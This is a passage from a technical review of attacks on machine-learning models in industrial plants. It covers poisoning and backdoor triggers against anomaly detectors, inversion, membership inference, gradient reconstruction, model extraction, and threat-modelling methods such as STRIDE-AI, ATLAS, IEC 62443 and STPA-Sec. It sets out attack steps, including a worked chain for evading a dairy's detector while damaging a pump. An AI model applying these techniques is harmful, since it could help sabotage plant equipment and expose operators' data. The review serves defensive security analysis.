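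The controllers made this much harder. They absorbed small and medium disturbances, while large ones tripped the safety alarms at once. The same attack could cause a shutdown or fail to, depending on when it started, and the poison itself made premature shutdowns more likely. The team had to build one model to predict how other signals would respond to the false readings and another to predict shutdowns. They dropped the back-gradient method, whose results were too erratic to train these predictors. With interpolation, all four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned stretches:

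| Attack | False reading | Alerts without poison | Alerts with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed flow, reported too high | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | Separator outflow, reported too high | 349 | 71, all just before the shutdown |
| 3 | Separator outflow, reported too low | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | Separator outflow, held at a fixed value | 133 | 0 |

The intruder in this experiment could run and crash a simulator as often as necessary, and one of the shutdown predictors drew on 19,537 test cases. Few real intruders would have comparable resources for a particular plant, so the experiment shows that poisoning can work even when the process reacts, but not that it would be practical.

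### Defences against gradual poisoning

The simplest defence is a tighter threshold. At τ = 0.1, the intruder needed more poison and some attacks failed. On the full SWaT dataset, lowering the threshold to 0.05 caused no false alarms, so the default of 0.2 was four times as high as necessary. A noisier plant would need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

Longer sequences also helped, and they lowered the detector's average F1 score on all SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

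The third defence runs two detectors, one with short sequences and one with long, and raises an alarm if either one does. On artificial signals, the larger of two attacks needed 8 poisoned stretches against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence one and 62 against the pair. The second detector therefore delayed the attack but did not prevent it. Pairing two different architectures might work better, since poisoned data made for an autoencoder never fooled the convolutional network, but the experiments did not include such a pair.

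### Planting a trigger

Gradual poisoning requires the intruder to know in advance what readings the planned attack will produce. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that the intruder could learn this by trying the attack and risk being caught, or by building a precise simulator, which is hard. They planted a backdoor instead.

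The attacker is an insider who can add records to the training data, or an outside company that trains the detector. The added records combine ordinary sensor readings with pump and valve settings that never occur together in the plant. The detector learns to treat this combination as normal. Later, during an attack, the attacker reports the same combination to the detector, which tends to accept whatever the sensors show.

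On 14 BATADAL attacks, the most effective version of the poisoning cut the detector's average recall to 0.19, 0.477 lower than without the trigger. The poisoning requires no model of the process, but the attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the data passing from the supervisory system to the detector. An owner could look for the poisoning by checking the training set for actuator combinations that the control logic never produces. This check would miss a trigger that is a rare but legitimate state.

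Backdoors could also affect models other than plant detectors. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that predicts whether a power grid will remain stable after a disturbance. The poisoned model classified normally until its trigger appeared, and in a real emergency its wrong prediction could delay the disconnection of generators. They also review poisoning in federated learning, where several sites train a shared model and a dishonest site can corrupt it.

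### Contaminated records in an archive

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026 by a team at Ontario Tech University, tests the offline route by trying to reproduce two ways an archive can be corrupted. Attack records may end up in the "normal" archive because someone failed to label them, misaligned the incident times or merged the wrong files. A compromised historian or faulty processing may also alter genuine normal records.

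The team trained eleven detectors on normal SWaT data and contaminated it in three ways:

- Random injection adds attack readings chosen at random and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise leaves the number of records unchanged but adds small random errors to some of them.

The contamination was equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. For each trained model, the team chose the alarm threshold on clean validation data that included labelled attacks, then measured performance on clean test data. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds. The table shows the largest fall in F1 across all twelve combinations of method and amount.

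| Detector | What it judges a reading by | F1, clean training | Attack readings missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its reconstruction of 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around its 20 nearest training points | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to its 10 nearest training points | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
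| Autoencoder | Its reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | A boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The main directions in which normal data vary | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | How common each signal's value is on its own | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
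| Cluster-based outlier factor | Eight clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five detectors that scored best without poisoning also had the largest drops when the data was poisoned. At 1% random injection, F1 dropped to about 0.40 for the local outlier factor, 0.34 for nearest neighbours, 0.31 for angle-based detection and 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder. In their worst settings, the first three of these scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that flagged every reading would also score 0.22, because about 12% of the test readings came from attacks.

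The same three detectors missed more than 70% of attack readings in at least one setting. The plain autoencoder's missed-attack rate stayed fairly low, but its F1 fell to 0.566 at 10% random injection. If it still caught about 80% of attack readings, as it did when trained on clean data, more than half of its alarms were false.

### Why good detectors failed

The three detectors that collapsed judge a reading by a few nearby training points. If someone adds attack readings to the training set, a similar attack reading later finds close neighbours and looks normal. For the nearest-neighbours detector, five are enough. At 1% contamination, the team added about 2,800 attack readings to roughly 277,000 normal ones. The neighbour-based detectors trained on a random sample of 50,000 readings. If the team drew that sample after the contamination, it would contain about 500 attack readings, an average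 of 14 for each of SWaT's 36 attacks.

The more stable detectors summarise the data as a whole. A few thousand odd readings barely move the main directions in which 277,000 readings vary, and each tree in the isolation forest uses only 256 readings, of which two or three are contaminated at a 1% poisoning rate. These detectors model normal operation more crudely, so they miss more attacks even without poisoning. The neighbour-based methods scored well on clean data because they capture fine detail, but this also makes them depend on every small group of training points being genuine. A clean test does not reveal this dependence because it includes no false neighbours.

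The experiment probably exaggerates the collapse. The team split the data at random for most of the detectors, so the planted readings often came from the same staged attack as the test readings, shortly before or after them. The team acknowledges that neighbouring moments can fall into different parts of the split. An intruder preparing a new attack has no recordings of it to plant. The result better fits the more ordinary case where staff leave the records of one incident in the archive and someone later repeats the attack.

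In other respects the design is too easy on the detectors. The team did not optimise the poison against each detector, and PCA might be less stable if they had. They cite earlier work on computer networks that distorted PCA-based detectors by shifting their model of normal traffic. Feature noise did almost no harm, but the team tried only small random errors of a single size, whereas an intruder would push readings in a consistent direction. The validation data was also clean, which protected the choice of threshold from poisoning.

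The team lists further limits. All the data come from one water plant, and the detectors were not all tuned equally, so the ranking applies only to these configurations, not to whole detector families. The team searched hundreds of settings for the neural networks and chose the final ones partly for their performance under similarity-targeted injection, which makes their middling robustness less impressive. The LSTM autoencoder also works on windows of 30 readings and used a different data split, so its scores are not exactly comparable with the others.

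### What a threat model needs to record

If a detector retrains online, anyone who can influence a sensor can write to its training data, even without a login. If it trains on an archive, so can the engineer who merges the exports, the operator who marks the start and end of an incident, and the supplier who trains the model. It helps to note what each of them can change, because the person who labels incidents can do as much harm as someone who alters values. One per cent of a month's readings is about seven hours, so a single shift of bad readings left in the archive could be enough to ruin a neighbour-based detector.

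Each retraining lets a patient intruder move the model one step further. Keeping the retraining schedule secret gives limited protection, since Kravchik and colleagues argue that the intruder can work from an estimate of the longest likely interval. They also found that retraining on a random mix of old and new data raised the amount of poison required but did not change the overall outcome. Never retraining would close this route, but drift between two SWaT recordings was enough to make a detector trained on the older one useless.

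The effect of poisoning can depend on whether the validation data come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a dairy exports both datasets from one historian, where someone has labelled attack readings as normal. When the detector correctly raises alarms on these readings during validation, the engineer mistakes them for false alarms and loosens the threshold to remove them, so validation fails to expose the poisoning.

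Clean validation data may also fail to expose poisoning. Kravchik's attacker chooses poisoned data that causes no alarms on normal readings, so a retrained detector passes any test that includes only normal operation. Testing each new version on recorded attacks would be a better check, but it can reveal poisoning only for attacks similar to the recorded ones.

Screening the training data for anomalies has a similar weakness. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) studies an attacker who compromises the sensor channel while engineers record the data they will use to design a controller. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading lies from the average, allowing for how much each signal usually varies and how signals vary together. Many different readings have the same score. For example, if two unrelated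 signals each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both lie at distance 5. The paper derives conditions under which an attacker can alter readings without changing any score, even for data the attacker has not yet seen. The attacker must know the true model of the system, which is a strong assumption. A second sensor measuring the same quantity, with its own log outside the attacker's reach, could still contradict the altered readings.

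## Experiments on inversion and model copying

Inversion gives an attacker information about a model's training data, and extraction gives them a working copy of the model. Unlike evasion and poisoning, these attacks leave the model working normally. Researchers have tested them on industrial models less often than evasion or poisoning, and much of the evidence on leaked training data comes from images, medical signals and electricity loads.

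### What a model could reveal

What an attacker could learn depends on the model's task. A product-identification model could reveal a recipe. A model that forecasts steam or electricity demand learns the plant's routine, so it could reveal shift times, production volumes and shutdowns. A setpoint optimiser could reveal operating limits, because an attacker who sends it extreme conditions can see which temperatures it never recommends exceeding. An anomaly detector could reveal which readings it treats as normal, including harmful ones that it overlooks.

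CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish engineering data, such as network and logic diagrams, which stay valuable for years, from short-lived process measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates. They warn that a trained model could retain such measurements but do not estimate how much it would keep.

*Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) studies attacks that identify individual appliances from a single series of measurements, a household's total electricity use. These attacks need the meter data and do not target a model, but they show why it would matter if an attacker reconstructed a load curve from one. A factory's curve might show when its furnace or largest compressor runs.

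### Working back from a model's answers

Suppose the dairy's product-identification model gives readings x a score p(x) for cream. To invert the model, the attacker starts from arbitrary readings, changes them slightly, keeps the changes that raise the score and repeats. The search looks for

x* = arg max [log p(x) − λR(x)],

where R(x) penalises implausible readings and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search can end at readings that no dairy would produce, because models are sometimes very confident about inputs unlike any in their training data. A successful search gives a typical profile for cream.

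An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how to change all the readings at once, without contacting the plant. An attacker without them needs about 21 queries to find the best direction for 20 readings, so a search of 100 steps takes about 2,100. According to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), generative models can make such black-box attacks better than their white-box equivalents, and public data can help further. These methods probably help less against a dairy, because recordings of pasteurisers are much scarcer than pictures of faces.

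*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey of connected devices, recommends returning a label without scores, which makes inversion harder. It also covers attacks that reconstruct sensor readings from feature vectors, the condensed descriptions a model computes internally. Owners who push features or summaries out of the OT network, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend, therefore cannot assume that the features are anonymous.

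Larger training sets reduce the risk to individual records. *SoK* (2025) benchmarks data reconstruction attacks using image-quality measures. In that benchmark, a memorisation score fell from 0.045 for models trained on 100 records to 0.008 for models trained on 20,000. A plant model may learn from hundreds of thousands of readings, but many are nearly identical, so the record count probably overstates the protection.

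### Recognising a customer in the training data

Membership inference needs fewer queries. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced shadow training, in which the attacker trains imitations of the target model on known data and learns how their answers differ between records they were trained on and records they weren't. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) reports that access to the target's parameters adds little, because the best attack relies mainly on the model's loss.

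*Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) applied membership inference to forecasting models. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger versions of the attack on electricity loads and on EEG recordings of brain activity. Each target model was trained on data from 20 people or customers, and the attacker trained 64 shadow models. The attacker could query the target and knew its architecture and training procedure, but not its parameters.

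The better of the two electricity forecasters had an average error of 7.3% of the load for customers in its training set and 10.2% for others. Attackers can use this gap to infer whether a customer was in the training set. A single record gives weak evidence, but all of a customer's records combined give much stronger evidence. On EEG data, several versions of the attack identified every person in the training set without wrongly identifying anyone else. The attacks worked less well on electricity loads, which are less distinctive and were sampled hourly.

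Johansson and colleagues call the electricity customers households, but they kept only those with average use of 200 to 2,000 units an hour. Their method of adding quarter-hour power readings suggests that the unit overstates consumption fourfold, but even then the smallest customer used about 50 kWh an hour. A home uses less than 1 kWh an hour, so these customers were probably businesses, which makes the result more relevant to industry.

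The risk grew with longer forecasts and with fewer customers in the training set. A supplier that trains a model on six plants therefore has more reason to worry than a utility with thousands of meters. If only one plant supplied the data, its membership is usually already known. The attack may be more useful to the model's owner, who can run it before release to measure how much the model has memorised.

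### Reconstructing load curves from shared gradients

In federated learning, each site keeps its own data and sends a central server a gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. The server uses the combined gradients to update the model.

A gradient can give away the data behind it. Take a model that predicts the next load from two earlier ones, with weights W = (0.5, 0.4) and bias b = 0.1. A site trains it on past loads x = (0.6, 0.8) and the actual next load y = 0.9. The prediction is 0.72. With squared error, the gradients are

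∇b = 2(0.72 − 0.9) = −0.36,

∇W = ∇b · x = (−0.216, −0.288).

The server divides ∇W by ∇b and recovers the past loads, 0.6 and 0.8. It then computes the prediction and recovers the next load as 0.72 + 0.36/2 = 0.9. If the site had averaged the gradients of two examples, the division would have given a blend of their past loads.

In a deeper network, this calculation recovers only the input to the last layer. The attacker therefore invents a load curve, computes its gradient and adjusts the curve until the gradient matches the one the site sent. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to forecasting models on three electricity datasets and one air-quality dataset. Its attacker is a server that follows the training protocol but tries to learn about the sites. The server knows the model and training settings and has similar data of its own.

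The attack reconstructed the data almost exactly from a simple fully connected network when each gradient came from one example. One example in the electricity datasets covers two days, one as input and one as the forecast target. Recurrent networks, which selectively discard information, were harder to invert.

The next table gives the reconstruction error for a convolutional forecaster attacked with gradient matching alone. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and the least successful attacks in the study had errors of about 1.5.

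| Examples per gradient | First day, Electricity 370 | Second day, Electricity 370 | First day, London | Second day, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | below 0.001 | 0.208 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.095 | 0.278 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 0.131 | 0.777 | 0.539 |

The reconstruction was already much worse with four examples, and Johansson and colleagues trained their forecasters in batches of 1,024. The experiment therefore shows that keeping raw data on site does not guarantee privacy, but it does not show that a typical industrial federation would leak its load curves. Owners who join a federation should ask how many examples go into each update and whether the server receives individual updates or only their sum.

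### Copying a model

An attacker can extract a model by collecting its answers to a set of inputs and training a new model on the pairs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that numerical answers reveal more per query than class labels, and that an attacker can save queries by choosing inputs on which the current copy is uncertain. Its extraction tests allowed 500 queries. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks that recover a model from a device's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, which suit an attacker with physical access to an edge device.

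The attacks differ a great deal in how many queries they need:

| Attack | Queries to the working model | Industrial deployments that could allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion from outputs | Often thousands, or none if the attacker has the parameters | Hosted diagnosis services, models stored on edge devices |
| Membership inference | About one per record tested | Hosted services that accept customers' data |
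| Reconstruction from gradients | None | Federated training run by a supplier or grid operator |
| Extraction | Hundreds or more, or none if the attacker has a log of answers | Hosted services, plants that record a model's inputs and outputs |

Johansson and colleagues' full test of one electricity customer used 14,881 overlapping records, which would take 620 days at one query per record and one query an hour. Limiting the number of queries would help against an attacker who has to query the model, but not against one who steals a log of its inputs and outputs. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping such logs for AI systems so that staff can audit decisions. This is sound advice, but the log contains what an attacker needs to copy the model, so it deserves the same protection as the model file.

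### Copying models trained on reactor simulators

*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's nuclear energy laboratory, covers several kinds of attack on ML for advanced reactors. It tests copying a model from its recorded answers. In this scenario, an outsider cannot reach the environment where engineers train a reactor's event classifier, so they recruit an insider who can connect to the working classifier.

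The researchers trained five victim models, recorded their answers to test inputs, and gave the input-output pairs to automated ML tools. These tools try many kinds of model and settings and keep the best, so the attacker needs little expertise. Three of the victim models learned from simulated reactor data to identify transients, which are departures from steady operation such as a pump trip or a ruptured steam line.

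| Victim model | Training data | Tool | How close the copy came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees (many randomised decision trees) | Reactor simulator, 11 types of transient | TPOT | At least 98% agreement |
| Nearest neighbours | Second reactor simulator, steady or transient | TPOT | "Near perfect" |
| Support vector classifier | First reactor simulator, two classes | TPOT | "Near perfect" |
| Deep and wide neural network | Images of handwritten digits | H2O, AutoKeras | 94% and 96% agreement |
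| Recurrent neural network | 10,000 artificial sine waves | TPOT, KerasTuner | Fair for one predicted point, poor for ten |

For the support vector classifier, TPOT had only 625 recorded answers and, in its simpler configuration, took at most five minutes per attempt. For the Extra Trees model, the researchers first restricted TPOT to the victim's exact design, then let it search freely. The free search did slightly better, so knowing the design did not help the attacker.

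The Extra Trees copies seem to have reproduced the victim's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The victim classified only 56.4% of load rejections (sudden drops in power demand) correctly, while the copies had a median accuracy of 98.8% on them. The copies' accuracy appears to measure agreement with the victim, not with the true event. If so, an attacker could use a copy to learn which transients the victim tends to misclassify. Spirito and colleagues instead treat such differences in accuracy as evidence that the victim and copies are fundamentally different.

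The report calls these experiments "inference attacks" or "model stealing", but the current term is extraction. The researchers did not reconstruct any training data, as they would have in inversion, for example by using the classifier to work out the typical pressures and temperatures of a coolant leak. The experiments also did not test the scenario's original aim, which was to find out which measurements the classifier uses. The copies received the same set of inputs as the victim.

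The test conditions favoured the attacker. The recorded answers came from the victim's own test set, which contained thousands of serious transients. An insider who recorded a working reactor for a month would see almost nothing but steady operation and could learn little about how the classifier recognises a coolant leak. They would have to submit their own inputs, perhaps from a simulator. The two harder victims, the neural networks, did not use reactor data, so the experiments provide little evidence about neural networks in a plant.

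Spirito and colleagues concluded that simple models are easy to copy, that neural networks are harder, and that protecting the data works better than choosing a complicated model. This concerned them because many proposals for nuclear plants favour simple models that are easy to explain. Owners should probably still prefer a model that engineers can check. Such a model is easier to copy only if someone obtains its inputs and outputs, and the owner can restrict access to those.

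### How little industrial evidence there is

Kim and colleagues searched for "inversion" when they compiled their survey of 101 studies. Of these, 46 concern attacks on AI, which they divide into 15 on poisoning, 20 on evasion and 11 on extraction. None of the 11 extraction studies reconstructs training data by inversion. Three are about membership inference, and the other eight copy or imitate models. Some of those eight concern general image classifiers or chips, not industrial processes.

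One of the three membership studies attacked an industrial process monitoring model through its query interface, and it is the survey's most direct evidence that a process model leaks information about its training data. The survey's discussion says that attackers can leak sensitive process data by querying models, which is a stronger claim than the reviewed studies support. The survey included only peer-reviewed, open-access papers in English, so it may have missed some work. But the two more recent results on electricity loads do not support the claim either, because one identifies customers whose data the attacker already holds and the other depends on access to gradients.

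Manufacturing research more often assumes that inversion is a threat. *Explainable Differential Privacy-Hyperdimensional Computing for Balancing Privacy and Transparency in Additive Manufacturing* (2024) treats it as a danger to models that monitor 3D printing, and proposes differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the output. This protects individual records better than it protects recipes, because a model that hides each batch can still reveal the recipe they share.

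### From a copy to an evasion attack

An attacker who has copied a model can test altered readings offline, without risking an alarm with every wrong guess. *HODA* (2021) calls this motive reconnaissance and distinguishes it from stealing a model for its own value. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which researchers built a substitute for a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity the plant does not measure directly. The researchers used the substitute to design false inputs when they could not access the original.

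An attack that evades a copy can still trigger the detector, even when the two agree on most readings. Suppose they agree on 98% of readings, each disagreement triggers an alarm, and an attack lasts 60 readings. If disagreements were independent, the chance of no alarm would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. In practice, disagreements probably cluster around unusual readings, which an attacker is more likely to use. The reactor copies would need testing on deliberately altered readings to show how useful they are for evasion.

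Some attackers would not need to copy the detector. In Erba and colleagues' study, the black-box attacker never queried the target, because an autoencoder learns from unlabelled normal data, which an intruder on the network can collect. Extraction is more useful against a classifier or a maintenance model, whose decisions depend on labels or repair records that are not sent with the sensor readings.

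## Proposed extensions to existing methods

The experiments show what attackers can do to a model under stated conditions. The owner of a plant still has to work out which of these attacks could happen there, and conventional methods give little help. Researchers, MITRE and a consultant have proposed extensions to these methods. The proposals differ mainly in where the analyst starts, which may be the data, a catalogue of attacks, the network architecture or the accident the owner wants to avoid.

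### STRIDE-AI: starting from the data

Analysts who use STRIDE tend to miss training data because their diagrams leave it out. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) addresses this by giving analysts a list of what an ML project produces. They also need the system's architecture and access to the developers.

The list follows a model's life from requirements to maintenance and contains seven data assets: requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data (extra training examples made by transforming existing ones), held-out test cases and inferences (the model's outputs). Mauri and Damiani describe how each can fail. For example, developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, so a single altered record may cause a false rise in error and end training too early.

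A failure of an asset violates one or more of six security properties, and each property corresponds to one STRIDE threat. Mauri and Damiani redefined the properties for ML:

| Property | Meaning for an ML system | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Anyone can verify that the model produced a given output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information the model uses or generates | Tampering |
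| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing beyond its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

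Two of these definitions differ noticeably from the conventional ones. A model that runs normally but produces noise counts as unavailable, so an attacker can deny service by poisoning the training data. Confidentiality covers what an observer can infer from the model as well as who can open its files. Mauri and Damiani make this precise by comparing the model with a second one, trained on the same data but with one record replaced by a random one. If the first model is confidential, observing it reveals no more about the original record than observing the second. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test because the training records are part of the model.

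Their example is a system that predicts equipment failures for Lightsource, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to a data logger, which signs them and forwards them to the company. The company labels the training data and streams them to an outside platform, TOREADOR, where the model learns. Mauri and Damiani trace the training data stream through the whole method:

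1. The stream is labelled data, so it needs authenticity and integrity.
2. The corresponding threats are spoofing and tampering. A spoofer could pose as the company to the platform, or as the platform to the company.
3. The analyst draws a tree of the ways each threat could happen. An attacker could tamper with the stream by adding false records or by changing the labels on genuine ones.
4. The analyst removes the branch for false records, because the loggers sign the readings. The branch for changed labels stays, because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed.
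5. The analyst scores the threats with DREAD, which averages ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing gets (5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) / 5 = 4.0 and tampering gets (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4, both medium risks.

The fourth step is useful because the tree shows that the signature does not cover the labels. An analyst who saw only that the readings were signed might have considered the stream safe. The scores are less useful because DREAD ratings are subjective, as Mauri and Damiani acknowledge, and lowering the damage rating for tampering by two points would make the two threats score the same.

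The fourth step also shows a weakness, because a signature proves that the logger sent a reading but not that the reading was true. If someone warmed a sensor, the logger would sign the false reading, and neither branch of the tree covers that case. Mauri and Damiani list nine assets in the Lightsource system, including the model's stored parameters, but assign confidentiality to none of them. The complete analysis therefore omits inversion and extraction, even though their definition of confidentiality describes what inversion violates.

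Later work uses similar ideas, though not necessarily this method. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build security into every stage of developing and running ML systems. The researchers applied ordinary STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars, using a data flow diagram that covers both training and operation. They rated each of the diagram's 16 elements for all six threats. They put poisoned images and evasion under both spoofing and tampering, and model theft and membership inference under information disclosure.

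The source of camera images received high ratings for spoofing and tampering, but the threats specific to ML did not come from STRIDE itself. A solution architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist identified the model's weaknesses. The team chose adversarial training as a defence after the data scientist showed that a standard evasion attack worked. This supports Shostack's view that STRIDE's categories are broad enough if the diagram is complete, but it suggests that someone on the team must already know the attacks.

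### ATLAS: adding a catalogue of attacks on AI

ATLAS can supply some of that knowledge. An analyst who already builds threat models from ATT&CK can also collect candidate techniques from ATLAS for every component that trains, stores or runs a model. The result is a longer list of techniques, ideally arranged in chains from the attacker's first step to the damage.

The July 2026 data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an August guide from the security company Expel, counts 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 and 46 for September 2025, so the catalogue has grown by more than half in under a year. Many of the additions concern AI agents and language models and matter little for a detector that reads pressures and flows. MITRE labels techniques by the kinds of AI they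 apply to, so an analyst can select only those marked "Predictive AI".

MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" is the next level, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in practice.

| Attack | ATLAS technique | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evade AI Model | Realized |
| Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
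| Extraction | Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Inversion | Invert AI Model | Feasible |
| Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible |
| Changing what a sensor measures | Physical Environment Access | Demonstrated |

An analyst should not copy these ratings into a plant's risk assessment, because they cover every use of AI. MITRE's description of evasion mentions malware detectors, network scanning and biometric login but no industrial process. The last entry in the table is probably the most useful addition for OT. It covers an attacker who influences a model through access to the place where its data are collected, as the person warming the dairy's pipe does.

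To see how the catalogues fit together, suppose an intruder wants to wear out the dairy's main pump over three weeks without alerting the anomaly detector:

| Step | Catalogue | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with a maintenance supplier's stolen password | ATLAS and ATT&CK | Valid Accounts |
| Copy normal readings from the historian | ATLAS | AI Artifact Collection |
| Train a substitute for the detector | ATLAS | Create Proxy AI Model |
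| Prepare readings that the substitute accepts | ATLAS | Craft Adversarial Data |
| Run the pump at a damaging speed | ATT&CK for ICS | Impair Process Control (a tactic) |
| Send the false readings to the detector | ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS | Unauthorized Message, Evade AI Model |
| The pump fails early | ATT&CK for ICS | Impact (a tactic) |

The action in the sixth step needs an entry from each catalogue. The ICS entry describes how a false message reaches the detector, and leads the analyst to authentication and network controls. The ATLAS entry describes what the message does to the model, and leads to tests of the model itself. An analyst using only ATT&CK for ICS would miss the substitute model, which the intruder can train offline where nobody at the plant could notice. With ATLAS alone, the analyst would miss the broken pump, because the Impact tactic in ATLAS covers harm to AI systems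 and data, not to physical equipment.

Analysts have to map ATLAS to ATT&CK for ICS themselves, because MITRE does not appear to have published an official mapping. Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics refer to a counterpart in the ATT&CK Enterprise matrix, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no ATT&CK counterpart. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK also put its new AI-focused techniques in the Enterprise matrix, while the ICS matrix, now with 78 techniques, gained entries on execution and on command and control.

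MITRE's *D3FEND for OT* adds historians, sensors and controllers to MITRE's catalogue of defences and links it to ATT&CK for ICS, but the additions do not include ML models. Some of the catalogue's defences would still help. For example, Operational Logic Validation, which checks whether a variable's state makes sense given the control logic, could catch the backdoor that Walita and colleagues planted with impossible pump and valve settings.

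### IEC 62443: putting the model inside the zones

Thermos, a consultant, proposes applying the rules for responsibilities, zones and conduits in IEC 62443 to everything that an industrial model depends on. This would cover questions that attack catalogues leave open, such as who is responsible for a supplier's training server. The method starts from the plant's existing drawing of zones and conduits and an inventory of data pipelines, training environments, model stores, update paths and the screens where operators see the model's advice. Thermos wants the owner to treat any of these as part of the control system's security architecture once it influences operational decisions.

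In the dairy, the supplier's server that retrains the anomaly detector would become a zone, even though it sits in another company's building. The historian export and the delivery of new models would become conduits. The owner would include the zone and conduits in the risk assessment, set a target security level for each zone and write the supplier's duties into the contract. This would close the gap in VDMA's example plant, where the model was not counted as an asset.

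But a model can satisfy every access rule and still give dangerous advice, so Thermos adds four kinds of validation evidence. The examples here apply them to a model that chooses the dairy's steam setpoint:

| Evidence | What the owner wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and control verification | Whether the drawing and the controls cover every data flow, model store, update path and supplier | The drawing shows the historian export, and the plant accepts new models only from the supplier's approved server |
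| Operational behaviour validation | Whether the model works under representative conditions and shows its uncertainty | Engineers run it on winter milk and with a dirty heat exchanger |
| Adversarial testing | Whether corrupted data, manipulated inputs or a compromised model can mislead it | Testers falsify one temperature reading and retrain a copy on an altered export |
| Deployment assurance | Whether the earlier evidence still holds after changes | The owner watches for drift, repeats the tests after each update and checks whether operators still question the advice |

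The evidence determines how much authority the model gets. Periodic review may be enough for models that give low-consequence advice. Models that can affect safety, production or compliance need stronger evidence, a manual override, a fallback, and somebody with the authority to switch the model off. Thermos recommends expanding a model's authority in stages as the owner collects evidence, rather than all at once because the technology seems mature.

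The evasion experiments support keeping behaviour validation separate from adversarial testing. The weakened support vector machine that Erba and Tippenhauer evaded with a flat line would have passed validation but failed the adversarial tests.

Thermos does not specify how many sensors a tester should falsify, how much training data to contaminate or what result counts as a pass. Its adversarial tests cover only attacks that mislead or degrade the model, so none of the four kinds of evidence addresses inversion or other leaks of training data. An owner would have to add a privacy test, such as the membership test that Johansson and colleagues' work makes possible. Thermos describes no plant that has followed the proposal.

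The committees behind IEC 62443 do not appear to have published a part on machine learning. Thermos mentions no work on one, though drafting may have begun without public notice. The clearest public sign of the committees' position is still Belliardi's view that security work on AI lags behind safety work. Until they publish such a part, owners who follow the proposal are relying on one consultant's reading of the standard.

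### STPA-Sec: starting from the accident

IEC 62443 and the two catalogues all direct the analyst to parts that need protection, whereas STPA-Sec starts with the accident. It builds on a theory by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of control instead of failures of components. Young and Leveson described the method in 2014. It avoids two problems that HAZOP, FMEA and LOPA have with attacks on ML, because the analyst needs neither a list of how a neural network can break nor a failure rate.

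The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses that the owner cannot accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. It includes operators, managers and regulators as well as machines.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon or continues too long.
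4. Work out why a controller might do these things, including how an attacker could cause them.

The output is a set of constraints, such as "the drive must not accept new speed limits over the network", each assigned to someone who can enforce it.

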